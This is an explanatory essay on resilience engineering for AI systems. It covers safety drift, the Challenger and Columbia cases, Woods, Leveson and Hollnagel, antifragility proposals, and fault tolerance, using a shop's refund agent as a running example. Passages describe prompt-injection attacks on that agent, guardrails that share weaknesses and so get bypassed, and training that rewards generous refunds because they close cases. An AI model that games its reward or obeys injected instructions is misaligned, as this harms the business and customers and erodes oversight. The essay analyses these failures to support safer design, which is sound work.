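# Resilience engineering for AI systems: tolerating failure and adapting without unsafe drift

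## What do resilience, adaptation and drift mean?

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety science that studies how complex systems keep working when something happens that their designers did not foresee. Its early cases came from hospitals, power plants, cockpits and space missions. The same questions apply to artificial intelligence (AI), because many AI systems work in open settings, fail in ways nobody anticipated and keep changing after release. Those changes can help a system recover from problems and keep up with its users' needs, but a series of individually useful changes can also weaken its safeguards.

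### From faulty parts to whole systems

Traditional safety engineering starts from components. An analyst lists the parts of a plant or an aircraft, estimates how often each one fails, adds barriers or spare units where the risk is too high, and later counts accidents to see whether the measures worked. This approach suits failures such as a stuck valve, but it explains much less about accidents in which most people did their jobs as usual.

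The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987 was one of these. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had spent decades on industrial risk, drew a causal tree of the accident that runs through ship design, cargo routines, passenger numbers, the berths in two harbours, time pressure from management and the crew's working patterns. People in separate departments were each trying to save time or money, and none of them could see how far the others had already reduced the ship's safety margin. Rasmussen read the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl the same way. In his view, whole organisations had moved towards an accident under pressure to cut costs, and the accidents were not a coincidence of independent faults.

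The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003 turned this line of thought into a field. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing at launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing the crew of seven. NASA had seen foam come off before. *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, states that foam may have come off on every mission, and that one ramp had shed foam on 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

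David Woods, an Ohio State University professor who had advised the board, testified to the US Senate that October. His statement, printed in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *The Future of NASA* (2016), described a "drift toward failure as defenses erode in the face of production pressure". He argued that NASA had taken the absence of disaster as proof that its precautions worked, and had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. An inquiry into a lost Mars probe had described similar trade-offs in 2000, but little changed. Woods proposed the "newly emerging field of Resilience Engineering" as part of the remedy.

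Fourteen researchers held the first symposium on resilience engineering in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004. The book that followed, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson, 2006), explains failure as a result of the adjustments people must make to cope with a complicated world. Time and resources are always short, so these adjustments are always approximate. They usually keep the work going, but occasionally they combine to cause an accident.

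The older methods are still useful. Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, treat the two approaches as complements. Risk management deals with specific threats that people can foresee, while resilience management is based on the premise that some threats will be missed. A shop that runs an AI system still needs backups for its servers, but it also needs a way to cope when the service goes wrong even though every server is working.

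### Robustness, resilience and graceful degradation

Researchers use the word "resilience" loosely. Mentges and colleagues cite a review that compared 251 definitions.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent consists of a language model (a program trained to produce text) and tools for looking up orders and paying refunds. A guardrail (a separate model or set of rules) screens customers' messages before they reach the agent and refunds before they go out.

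Robustness is the ability to withstand known disturbances without changing. The shop's engineers expect misspelt questions, a rush before Christmas and customers who tell the agent to ignore its rules. They test the agent on all three, and it copes.

Resilience is the ability to keep or regain acceptable operation under disturbances, including ones nobody planned for. Suppose a courier firm goes bankrupt overnight, thousands of parcels disappear, and the refund policy has no category for them. An agent that is only robust keeps telling customers to wait for deliveries that will never come. In a resilient service, the many similar complaints trigger an alarm, the agent passes the parcel cases to staff, the staff write a temporary rule, and customers are getting refunds by evening. The staff count as part of the system here, as they do in most of the field's cases.

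Graceful degradation means losing function in small, predictable steps instead of all at once. If the guardrail's server crashes, the agent can stop paying refunds and still answer questions about orders. If the order database fails too, the agent can take the customer's name and transfer them to a person. A badly designed agent might shut down, or keep paying refunds with nothing to check them. Unchecked refunds are the more dangerous failure because the service still looks healthy from the outside.

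A system can become more robust without becoming more resilient. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, draws on work by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, who found that systems optimised against expected disturbances become fragile to unexpected ones and to design flaws. Woods argues that as such systems grow, their average performance improves, but large collapses make up a bigger share of their failures. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in the worst case.

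To sort out the competing uses of the word, Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, distinguished four senses:

- Rebound is the return to normal after a shock, as when the shop restores its service after a power cut.
- Robustness, which many writers simply call resilience, is the ability to absorb disturbances that designers have modelled well.
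- Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past its limits. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at the limit.
- Sustained adaptability belongs to systems whose structure keeps them able to adapt through many cycles of change.

Spending money on one of these can weaken another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which withstand more than wooden ones but cost more and make it harder to restore the line once it is down.

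In *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, Hollnagel (2010), a specialist in human reliability and co-editor of the 2006 book, named four abilities that an organisation must have. The example of the bankrupt courier involves all four.

- To respond is to detect an event, judge that it matters, and have both a plan and the means to act in time. The shop needs staff who can take over the parcel cases that day.
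- To monitor is to watch for signs that come before trouble, such as a rise in repeated questions about one courier. Figures on last month's losses arrive too late.
- To anticipate is to think beyond current operations, for instance about what the shop would do if any large supplier failed.
- To learn is to change behaviour because of experience. Hollnagel adds that filling a database with accident statistics does not count, and that an organisation can learn the wrong lesson.

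He observed that all organisations put some effort into responding and many put some into learning, though often by rote. Fewer keep monitoring after a long quiet period, and very few make a serious effort to anticipate. Since a year without accidents may reflect luck, his method rates each ability on a scale from "excellent" to "missing" rather than relying on accident counts.

Hollnagel also concluded that a resilient organisation is a safe one, because nothing can go right and wrong at the same time. This is true only if "right" includes safety. A refund can please the customer and close the case but still go to a fraudster. A system that counts such refunds as successes and learns from them will repeat them, so it can be resilient without being safe.

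### How practice drifts towards danger

Rasmussen's 1997 paper contains the best-known model of how drift happens. Rasmussen represents everything an organisation might do as a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes more than people will accept if it crosses the second. The third is the limit of functionally acceptable performance, beyond which errors and accidents occur.

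Inside the space, people keep trying small variations in how they work. Rasmussen compared these to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. But two pressures give the variations an overall direction. Management pushes for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job, which moves them away from overload. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary, and people get little warning that they are near it, whereas they can tell when they are running out of money or time.

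A simple calculation, which is not in Rasmussen's paper, shows how even a weak slope can come to outweigh random variation. Suppose each change moves practice by a random amount of typical size *s*, plus a steady push *d* towards the boundary. After *n* changes, the random movement typically totals *s*√*n* and the push totals *nd*. If *d* is a tenth of *s*, then after 25 changes the push totals 2.5*s* and the random movement 5*s*, so an observer would have trouble seeing any trend. After 400 changes, the push totals 40*s* and the random movement 20*s*, so the trend dominates even though the individual steps are no larger than before.

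Layers of protection can make this movement even harder to see. In a plant with several independent defences, breaking one has no immediate visible effect, so nobody corrects it. Whether one worker's shortcut is safe then depends on the shortcuts others have taken elsewhere. Rasmussen inferred that such defences tend to decay over time where cost pressure dominates, until normal variation in someone's behaviour sets off an accident.

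Safety campaigns counter drift, but only while they last. Wider safety margins help less than one would hope because people adapt to them. Rasmussen gives anti-lock brakes and radar as examples. He thought it more promising to identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them practise coping there.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and explained why the people involved so often see nothing wrong. NASA lost Challenger in 1986 when rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online account of the drift literature, reports that engineers had found O-ring damage on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, although the design allowed for no joint failures. Each of those flights returned safely. Managers signed waivers, and the programme came to expect damage that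 had once broken its rules. The day of the Challenger launch was unusually cold, and the seals failed completely.

Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in a 1996 book. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how departures from the norm become ingrained through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. Vaughan disagreed with the official inquiry and concluded that the Challenger accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". Seventeen years after that accident, following the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as a cause. "We were comfortable with it," he told reporters. Vaughan thought his predecessor might have said the same about the O-rings. Rasmussen's slopes explain what pushes practice towards the edge, and Vaughan's account adds that the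 standard for judging each step can shift with the practice.

The evidence for these models is limited. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but because it was built from Rasmussen's description, it provides little evidence of how often real organisations behave that way. The historical cases have a different weakness, since researchers chose them because they ended in disaster. Woods warned the Senate about hindsight bias. In the typical experiment, two groups judge the same conduct, and the group told of a bad outcome consistently rates the conduct as worse.

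*Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes two critics who go further. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as often as they precede accidents. Hollnagel holds that variation in how people work usually leads to a "drift to success", as they learn to handle uncertainty. Both objections seem sound, and they rule out treating every departure from procedure as a warning. But a long run of successes can still coincide with a shrinking safety margin. Telling good drift from bad requires some measure of the distance to the boundary, which counting broken rules does not provide.

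Unsafe drift is a gradual loss of safety through changes that each looked acceptable or useful. The shop's guardrail could drift like this. It blocks some honest refunds, customers complain, and staff loosen it slightly. Complaints fall the same day, but the losses from missed fraud appear months later, if anyone measures them. If the guardrail starts by stopping 95 of every 100 fraudulent requests, and the shop accepts any update that performs no more than one point worse than the version before, then after ten updates it may stop only 85, even though each update passed its check.

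### What changes in an AI system after release

Adaptation here means any lasting change that experience makes to a deployed system. An AI product has several parts that can change, not only a model that keeps training itself, as people often picture. Different people control these parts, which change at very different speeds.

| Part | In the shop's agent | Who or what usually changes it | Typical pace |
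|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the language model that determine its behaviour | The model's developer, or the shop through further training | Weeks or months; faster if training runs continuously |
| Memory | Stored notes on customers and past cases | The agent, and indirectly any customer who writes to it | Every conversation |
| Tools | The order database, the refund system, programs the agent can run | The shop's engineers and outside suppliers; some agents write their own | Days to months, sometimes without notice |
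| Workflow | Written instructions, the order of steps, the points where a person must approve | The shop's staff, or the agent itself in some designs | Minutes to weeks |
| Guardrail | The screening model, its threshold and its list of blocked patterns | Security staff, a supplier or an automatic learning process | Minutes for a rule, longer for retraining |

Engineers call an agent self-evolving when its weights, memory, tools or workflow change during use as a result of its own experience. An adaptive defence is a guardrail that people or software update in response to the attacks and errors it encounters. Even if the shop has neither, its system may change every week, because the model's developer, the guardrail's supplier and the shop's staff each make changes for their own reasons. It is quite possible that nobody sees all these changes together, as with the departments behind the Zeebrugge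 ferry.

Changes to the weights are the hardest to inspect. A language model is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets them. The training program runs the model on examples, computes a single number *L* for how badly it did, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers *L*:

new weights = old weights − *η* × (slope of *L*)

The factor *η* sets the size of the step, and the program repeats the step many thousands of times. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a trained model with new data, such as the shop's best conversations from last year. *L* is then calculated only from those conversations. If none of them shows the agent refusing a fraudulent refund, no term in the formula penalises the loss of that behaviour, and the update may weaken it. Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting when training on something new causes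 a model to lose behaviour it learned earlier.

Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of example answers. The model tries out responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The outcome therefore depends on what earns a high score. If the shop rewards closed cases, training will favour generous refunds, whether or not anyone intended it, because they close cases quickly.

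Changes to an agent's memory or workflow can alter its behaviour without changing its weights. An agent that stores the note "customers with damaged goods do not need to send a photo" may act on it in every later case. Such a note is easier to read and delete than a change spread over billions of weights, but it is also far easier to create, and a malicious customer may have prompted the agent to write it.

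The surroundings also change. Machine-learning engineers call it distribution shift when the inputs a system receives in use differ from those in its training or tests. New products bring new questions, fraudsters change their wording once a guardrail blocks the old one, and a courier goes bankrupt. A model may perform worse than it did in its tests, even if it is unchanged, because the tests sampled conditions that have since changed.

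A test result applies to one version of a system and one range of inputs. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 5,000 conversations in January and finds it acceptable. If the shop then freezes every part it controls, by June customers will be asking about goods and fraudsters will be trying tricks that don't appear in those conversations. If it instead updates the agent every week to keep up, by June the January result will describe a version more than twenty updates old.

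## Which ideas from resilience engineering apply to AI?

If a test result describes only one version of a system in one set of conditions, the operators of a changing system need more than tests. David Woods wants systems that detect when they are running out of capacity and get help in time. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics who edited the field's founding book with Woods and Hollnagel, wants controls that keep a system out of dangerous states. Two groups of machine-learning researchers want AI systems to become safer by learning from shocks and attacks. The first two ideas draw on decades of accident studies, mostly of pilots, nurses and plant operators. The machine-learning proposals address AI directly but rest mainly on argument.

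### Noticing the limit before reaching it

The blog post *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) states the two assumptions behind Woods's theory of graceful extensibility: resources are always finite, and change is ongoing. Every system therefore has a limit to what it can adapt to, and events will eventually push it to that limit, where it must extend its capacity to adapt or collapse.

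In practice, people usually do the adapting. *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains that when a failure is completely new, the operators have to work out what to do on the fly and then change the system themselves, as the shop's staff did with their temporary refund rule.

Much of the theory concerns saturation, the point at which a system has used up its capacity to respond. A team close to saturation has to notice this and ask early for help from others with spare capacity. Suppose the online shop's staff can settle 40 of the AI agent's difficult cases an hour and usually receive 30. After the courier's bankruptcy they receive 55, so the backlog grows by 15 an hour. Colleagues from another department need three hours to arrive. They will find 45 cases waiting if the manager calls them at once, but 105 if the manager first lets 60 pile up.

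An AI agent could use the same rule and hand work over before it reaches its limit, but it needs a way to measure how close the limit is. Tired staff slow down and complain, whereas a language model answers a question far outside its experience as quickly and smoothly as a familiar one, so its speed doesn't indicate when it is near its limit. The shop would have to track other things, such as the share of conversations unlike any in its tests, or how often customers come back with the same problem.

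In a lecture abstract for the IEEE Control Systems Society, Woods wrote that all adaptive systems at all scales must have graceful extensibility, and his slides (Woods, 2019) list examples from cells to social systems. The same slides trace the empirical patterns to studies of how people cope with complexity. The theory's two assumptions are hard to dispute, but they predict little by themselves, because an engineer can know that a limit exists without knowing where it is. Woods also warns in *The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems* that adaptations can make a system brittle later if nobody manages them.

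### When the safety automation fails

In December 2025, Woods applied these ideas to AI agents in a talk, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025). His slides describe the current course as "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice". He revived a warning about literal-minded machines that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave in 1950. Such a machine acts correctly according to its model of the world but cannot tell when the world no longer matches that model. The more authority people delegate to it, the more damage the mismatch can do.

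Woods's main evidence was *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (Rayo and colleagues, 2025), a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. It traced how the automation, the crew's understanding and the actual situation diverged in each case, and how crews dealt with the mismatch. Woods lists the findings in full.

Some automated systems overruled crews who were trying to fix a worsening situation. Others compensated for a fault elsewhere and, in doing so, put the aircraft into unusual states that were even harder to recover from. Automated failure mitigations, which exist to catch problems in other automation, could fail too. They delayed or misled the crew's diagnosis when they missed a fault, and could prompt the crew to do the wrong thing when they raised a false alert. Complex connections could also hide a weakness shared by two apparently separate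 backups.

A guardrail is a failure mitigation in this sense. If the shop's staff stop reading refund requests because the guardrail screens them, a fraud it misses will probably get further than it would have without the guardrail. If the guardrail and the agent use the same language model, the same trick may work on both, even though the system diagram shows two layers.

The study has clear limits as evidence about AI. Its eighteen cases of trouble show that these failures happen, but not how often, and they leave out flights on which the same automation prevented an accident. Most cockpit automation also behaves more predictably than a language model, which seems to make the warning stronger for AI but means the comparison is still an analogy.

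Flight crews were central to resolving the problems, mainly by deciding which automated systems should run and what each should control. This took training, time and suitable controls. Woods wants similar support for people who supervise AI agents, including displays of what each agent will do next and tests in which people and agents face disruptions together. So far, such displays exist only as custom examples. Having a human reviewer also does not guarantee good results. Woods cites a study in which AI assistance helped or harmed people's work depending on how difficult the problem was, and explanations from the AI did not improve joint performance.

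### Safety as control

Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, starts from the losses that stakeholders refuse to accept. Engineers then identify the hazards, the system states that can lead to those losses, and work out how each could arise. The best remedy is a design that cannot enter the hazardous state. If that is impossible or too costly, they make the state rarer, and failing that they limit the harm. For example, hospitals can prevent staff from connecting a feeding tube to an oxygen line by buying tubes that do not fit together. A written policy would reduce wrong connections but probably not end them.

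A system's safety constraints are the rules that keep it out of hazardous states. A control structure of machines, operators, managers and regulators enforces them. Each acts on the part of the system below it and needs feedback about the result. An accident means that this control was inadequate, even if no part broke. Leveson describes a nurse who did not give a patient a drug before surgery. The nurse had never needed to give it in similar cases, but this operation was new to the hospital. Nobody had told the nurse about the change, and the usual handover did not mention the drug. The electronic record did not specify who was responsible for giving it, and everyone thought someone else was doing so.

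In the shop, one hazard is a refund to someone who never paid. The engineers can build the refund tool so that it sends money only to the card used for the purchase, and never more than the purchase price. This constraint holds whatever the language model writes, so people can rely on it without having to predict the model's behaviour.

Leveson disagrees with Hollnagel, who distinguishes two kinds of safety work. In Safety-I, his name for the traditional kind, people try to make as few things as possible go wrong, and mostly react to accidents. In Safety-II, they try to make as many things as possible go right, and treat people's everyday adjustments as a resource. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replied that Safety-I has "very little or no resemblance" to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She says they have always tried to prevent accidents before the first one occurs.

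Her 2026 paper adds that "going right" is too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its production quota while releasing more poison. If "right" means only that no accident happens, Hollnagel's advice to study success instead of failure is empty. She also thinks people learn little from success. Hospitals had used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with changes in how operators worked, caused a massive overdose.

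The resilience engineers' reply, as summarised in *safe by design* (2020), is that every design is incomplete, operators fill the gaps, and investigators tend to notice operators' adaptations only when one goes wrong. In remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation, Hollnagel called Safety-II different from Safety-I in many ways but complementary to it. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, write that patient safety did develop around linear models of error and compliance, and credit Hollnagel with an alternative. If they are right, Safety-I may be a fair description of some hospitals but a poor one of aviation engineering.

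Much of the dispute depends on how far designers can foresee a system's behaviour. *safe by design* quotes an unpublished paper in which Leveson wrote that it is "usually possible to predict the emergent behavior" of engineered systems, meaning behaviour that arises from interactions among the parts. This claim is weaker for language models, because engineers cannot tell from a model's weights what it will do next, and that favours the resilience engineers. But Leveson's complaint that success is vaguely defined matters even more for AI than for hospitals, because a training program needs an exact target.

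The two sides disagree less than their quarrel suggests about how people can rescue a failing system. Leveson agrees that people are valuable because they can deal with the unexpected, but insists that the system's design must allow them to. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, highly trained operators could do little after the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement and their instruments lost power. Leveson draws three conditions from Rasmussen's work, and the cockpit failures that Rayo and colleagues found match them closely.

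| What people need | How cockpits fell short | What the shop could provide |
|---|---|---|
| A sign that a hazardous state has begun | Cues were ambiguous, or too many alerts hid the important one | An alarm on unusual refund totals that does not depend on the guardrail |
| Accurate information while there is time to act | Automation sped events up or misbehaved at the busiest moment | A waiting period before large refunds leave the account |
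| The means to intervene | Systems overruled the crew, or were hard to reconfigure | A switch that stops refunds but leaves order tracking on |

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, has drawn on both Leveson and Woods. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) starts with ordinary safety engineering, in which engineers define the conditions the system will operate in, divide them into scenarios and agree on an acceptable risk. Machine-learning teams often start instead from whatever data they can find. Their statistical guarantees then cover only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and errors can be arbitrarily large where those data are sparse. Dietterich recommends collecting data deliberately for every scenario.

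Dietterich takes the idea of safety as control from Leveson. Organisations and regulators are the controllers, and the disturbances include budget cuts as well as new hazards. The controllers need warnings before anyone is harmed, and anomalies and near misses can provide them. Some near misses are hard to see. Suppose a self-driving car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car's log shows the required distance, though the car would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. Likewise, if a shop's agent approves a fraudulent refund and the bank happens to block it, the shop's accounts show no loss and the agent doesn't learn from the mistake. Dietterich considers methods for detecting anomalies mature, though none can guarantee to find every kind of novelty. Methods for detecting these counterfactual near misses still need work.

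He takes from Woods the idea that a resilient system is "poised to adapt". He treats a finished design as one of many that the engineers could have chosen, and wants them to be ready to resume the design process when conditions change. For the shop, this would mean keeping its hazard analysis, its tests and the alternatives it rejected. If a new kind of fraud appeared, the engineers could then revisit and change an earlier decision, such as letting the agent pay without human approval.

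Dietterich acknowledges that general-purpose AI fits this framework badly. It has a very wide range of possible harms, it usually has no defined operating conditions, and the institutions that would act as its controller are poorly developed. The framework suits the shop's refund service much better than the general-purpose model it runs on.

### Can a system gain from shocks?

Dietterich wants engineers to learn from near misses, whereas Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), want the AI system's own safety to improve under stress. They borrow the term "antifragile" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for things that improve when shocked. In their view, developers treat robustness as something to certify once, before release, even though attackers and users keep changing. They propose controlled exposure to rare events,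 monitoring for new attacks and safe stress tests throughout deployment.

One argument concerns how the real environment differs from the environment as an agent, or its developers, perceive it. Suppose the agent chooses a plan that looks worth 100 points but is really worth 60, because its model treats a rare disaster as impossible. The best plan looks worth 95 and is really worth between 92 and 98. The agent loses at least 92 − 60 = 32 points by trusting its model. More training on familiar data will not help if the disaster never appears in that data.

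Jin and Lee cite a theorem that such a mismatch can be constructed in any environment with at least three states and two steps, and they conclude that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems. The theorem is weaker than that conclusion because it shows only that a bad enough model of the world could exist for almost any environment, not that every deployed system has one.

Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, had already given antifragility a mathematical definition based on regret. Regret compares the losses a learner suffers with those of a well-chosen sequence of decisions, which may change as conditions do:

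regret = learner's total loss − total loss of the comparison decisions

Let *V* measure how much the environment varies over the whole period. Jin calls a system antifragile if its regret equals *h*(*V*), where *h* is a strictly concave function that never exceeds *V*. Each extra unit of variation therefore adds less regret than the last. The definition also has an "order" *K*, the number of steps for which the comparison decision stays fixed before it may change. Order 1 is the hardest case because the comparison decision can change at every step.

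Suppose *V* counts how often fraudsters change tactics in a year, and regret measures the shop's avoidable losses in thousands of pounds. One guardrail has a regret of *V*/2 and another a regret of √*V*:

| Changes of tactics (*V*) | Regret of *V*/2 | Regret of √*V* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 64 | 32 | 8 |

The second guardrail fits the definition over this range and copes far better with a turbulent year. Yet it still loses £8,000 in that year, compared with £2,000 in the quiet one. Each new shock adds less to the loss than the one before, which is valuable, but measured by regret the guardrail has not gained from the shocks. No guardrail that fits the definition can do so if *V* can grow without limit, because a concave function that is never negative cannot fall over an unlimited range.

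Even this much may be impossible in the worst case. Jin discusses an earlier proof that, for some sequences of events, regret grows at least in proportion to √(*T*(1 + *V*)), where *T* is the number of decisions. With 100 decisions and a *V* of 99, the expression equals 100, so regret grows in step with the number of decisions and the learner never catches up. In proofs of this kind, an adversary can choose changes that nobody could predict. Jin answers that real environments usually have some structure that a learner can exploit, such as hidden conditions that recur. But Jin concedes that a model that assumes smooth or predictable change may leave out the surprises that matter.

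A system can learn from a shock only if it survives, somebody recognises the loss, and part of the pattern will return. For example, the shop's guardrail can learn a good deal from a burst of false damage claims that reuse the same photograph, provided that banks report the fraud. If nobody discovers the fraud, the guardrail learns to treat such refunds as acceptable. An error that wipes the only copy of the order database does damage without helping the system improve. Attackers complicate matters because they can choose which shocks a learning system receives.

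Jin and Lee accept much of this. They want to keep conventional safeguards and to run stress tests in simulation or on a small scale, where failures are recoverable. They argue that frequent updates are not enough, because new weaknesses can appear faster than any patch cycle. They give examples of existing practices that improve models under pressure, such as rounds of training on questions that people wrote to defeat a model, but acknowledge that these examples capture only part of what they mean by antifragility.

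The claim that unchallenged systems can "atrophy" fits catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that keeps training on a narrow task loses other abilities. A model whose weights are frozen does not weaken from disuse the way a muscle does.

### A wind tunnel for attacks

*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sketches a possible design for a system that trains on attacks. The name stands for "resistant and resilient AI", where resistance means roughly what engineers usually call robustness. The ICML 2026 listing includes the proposal as a position paper.

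The design has a fast safety model and a slow one. The fast model is a light filter that screens inputs and outputs, learns new threats quickly and passes doubtful cases on. The slow model is a large one that writes the answers, reasons about their risks and learns more gradually from experience. Both train in a "safety wind tunnel", a simulation in which an attacker model invents attacks and a verifier judges whether the defence has failed. Attacks seen in real use help keep the attacker model up to date.

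Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a photograph of a broken vase, the shop's filter misses it, and an employee reports it. The attacker model produces hundreds of variations, and the verifier marks those that would have won a refund. The filter learns to block these within a day, while the slow model trains for longer on the general tactic of hiding instructions in evidence.

The paper reports no experiment with the assembled system, which is so far only a design. It cites existing work on the separate parts, such as content filters, automated attackers and verifiers, but does not show that training them all together for months makes the whole system safer.

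The paper supports its promise of continual safety with a proof by induction. It assumes that some initial system lies within a defined safety margin, and that some updating process turns any system within the margin into another one within it, so every later version is safe. The logic is correct, but almost all of the difficulty is in satisfying the second assumption. If each update had an independent 99 percent chance of staying within the margin, the chance of 100 updates in a row staying within it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

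Sun and colleagues expect that some events will still break the margin. The system should then stop, use trusted earlier versions to diagnose the failure, redefine the margin and build a new checkpoint. This is sensible, but it restarts the proof instead of completing it, and the earlier versions passed their checks under earlier conditions. The verifier, an automated failure mitigation like those in the aviation cases, is another weak point. If it overlooks one kind of attack, the models will keep training as though that attack were harmless.

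### What experience with people leaves open

The best evidence for resilience engineering comes from settings where skilled people adapt to problems. These people usually know when they are improvising. An engineer who bypasses a faulty valve at night knows that the bypass is temporary, watches it more closely and tells the next shift. Colleagues can ask why it is there and object to it.

AI agents can also find new ways around obstacles, sometimes very good ones. But the studies of pilots and hospital staff are no reason to expect that an agent will recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation, or tell anyone. This is Wiener's problem of the machine that cannot check its model against the world. The effects can also be wider, since a nurse's workaround affects that nurse's patients, but a habit that an agent stores in shared memory can affect every conversation from the next minute on.

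The field's argument for giving frontline workers more freedom therefore does not automatically extend to AI agents. Woods's advice to monitor spare capacity and call for help early applies more easily, as long as engineers can find signals that do not depend on the agent's own judgement. Leveson's constraints apply best, because a cap on refunds works the same way whether a person or a program is improvising.

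The research on organisations applies most directly, since people still run the firms that deploy AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the AI security writer Johann Rehberger, who applies Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. Rehberger argues that language models do not follow their own instructions reliably, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies let their output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and relax their checks or drop human oversight.

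Rehberger describes a pattern but doesn't count how many firms fit it. Reducing oversight also isn't always deviance, since a firm that has measured its agent's errors and limited the harm they can do may have good reason to stop reviewing every action. But a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If an agent handles 3,000 messages without a successful attack, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of successful attacks is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service with a million messages a year could still suffer 1,000 successful attacks. The calculation also assumes that future messages will resemble past ones, but attackers can wait until the agent controls something worth stealing.

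NASA's engineers could examine damaged O-rings after a safe flight, but if an agent reads a malicious instruction and happens not to follow it, the company may have no sign that anyone tried to manipulate the agent.

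## How does an AI system survive the failure of its parts?

Engineers of aircraft computers and telephone exchanges have long assumed that some parts will fail without warning. Their field, dependable computing, studies how a system can still work correctly when parts fail. Most of its methods also apply to AI, but language models are harder to handle because they often fail while appearing to work.

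### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the field's standard vocabulary. A fault is an underlying cause, such as a bug or a wrong setting. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the service goes wrong for its users. A fault may lie dormant until some event activates it, and the resulting error can then spread from part to part until the service fails. *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* (Laprie) adds that one system's failure can cause a fault in the next.

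Suppose a courier's software starts to send dates with the month first, while the online shop's AI agent reads them with the day first. Nothing goes wrong until a parcel due on 5 December appears in the records as "12/05". The agent concludes that the parcel has been missing since 12 May (an error) and refunds a customer whose parcel will arrive the next day (a failure). The refund marks the goods as lost in the stock system, so the shop orders replacements it doesn't need. A date such as "12/25" would have produced an error message instead, because there is no 25th month.

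Engineers can prevent faults, remove them, forecast them or tolerate them. Tolerance matters a great deal for language models because nobody can find and remove every fault in billions of weights. It relies on several ways of stopping a fault from leading to a failure.

| Means | How it breaks the chain | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A second part does the same job, so one part's error need not become a failure | Two guardrails check every refund |
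| Diversity | The parts differ, so one fault is less likely to affect both | One guardrail is a language model, the other ordinary code |
| Isolation | A barrier keeps an error from spreading | The program that reads customers' photos cannot pay refunds |
| Graceful degradation | The system gives up one function and keeps the rest | Refunds stop, order tracking continues |
| Recovery | People or software replace the wrong state with a good one | Staff reload the order records from a backup |

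### What a second checker adds

Suppose each of the shop's two guardrails misses 5 percent of fraudulent refund requests. If they fail independently, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of these requests, so 25 out of 10,000 get through.

Now suppose a fifth of each guardrail's misses have a common cause, such as a trick that neither supplier has seen. Both then miss the same 1 percent of requests. Their remaining misses, 4 percent each, are still independent and coincide in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16 percent of cases. The joint miss rate is about 1.16 percent, and 116 fraudulent requests get through. A third guardrail with the same weakness would only reduce this to about 101, because the 100 requests that exploit the weakness pass all three.

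Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on the output. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 versions written at two universities from one specification. They ran each version through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded computing.

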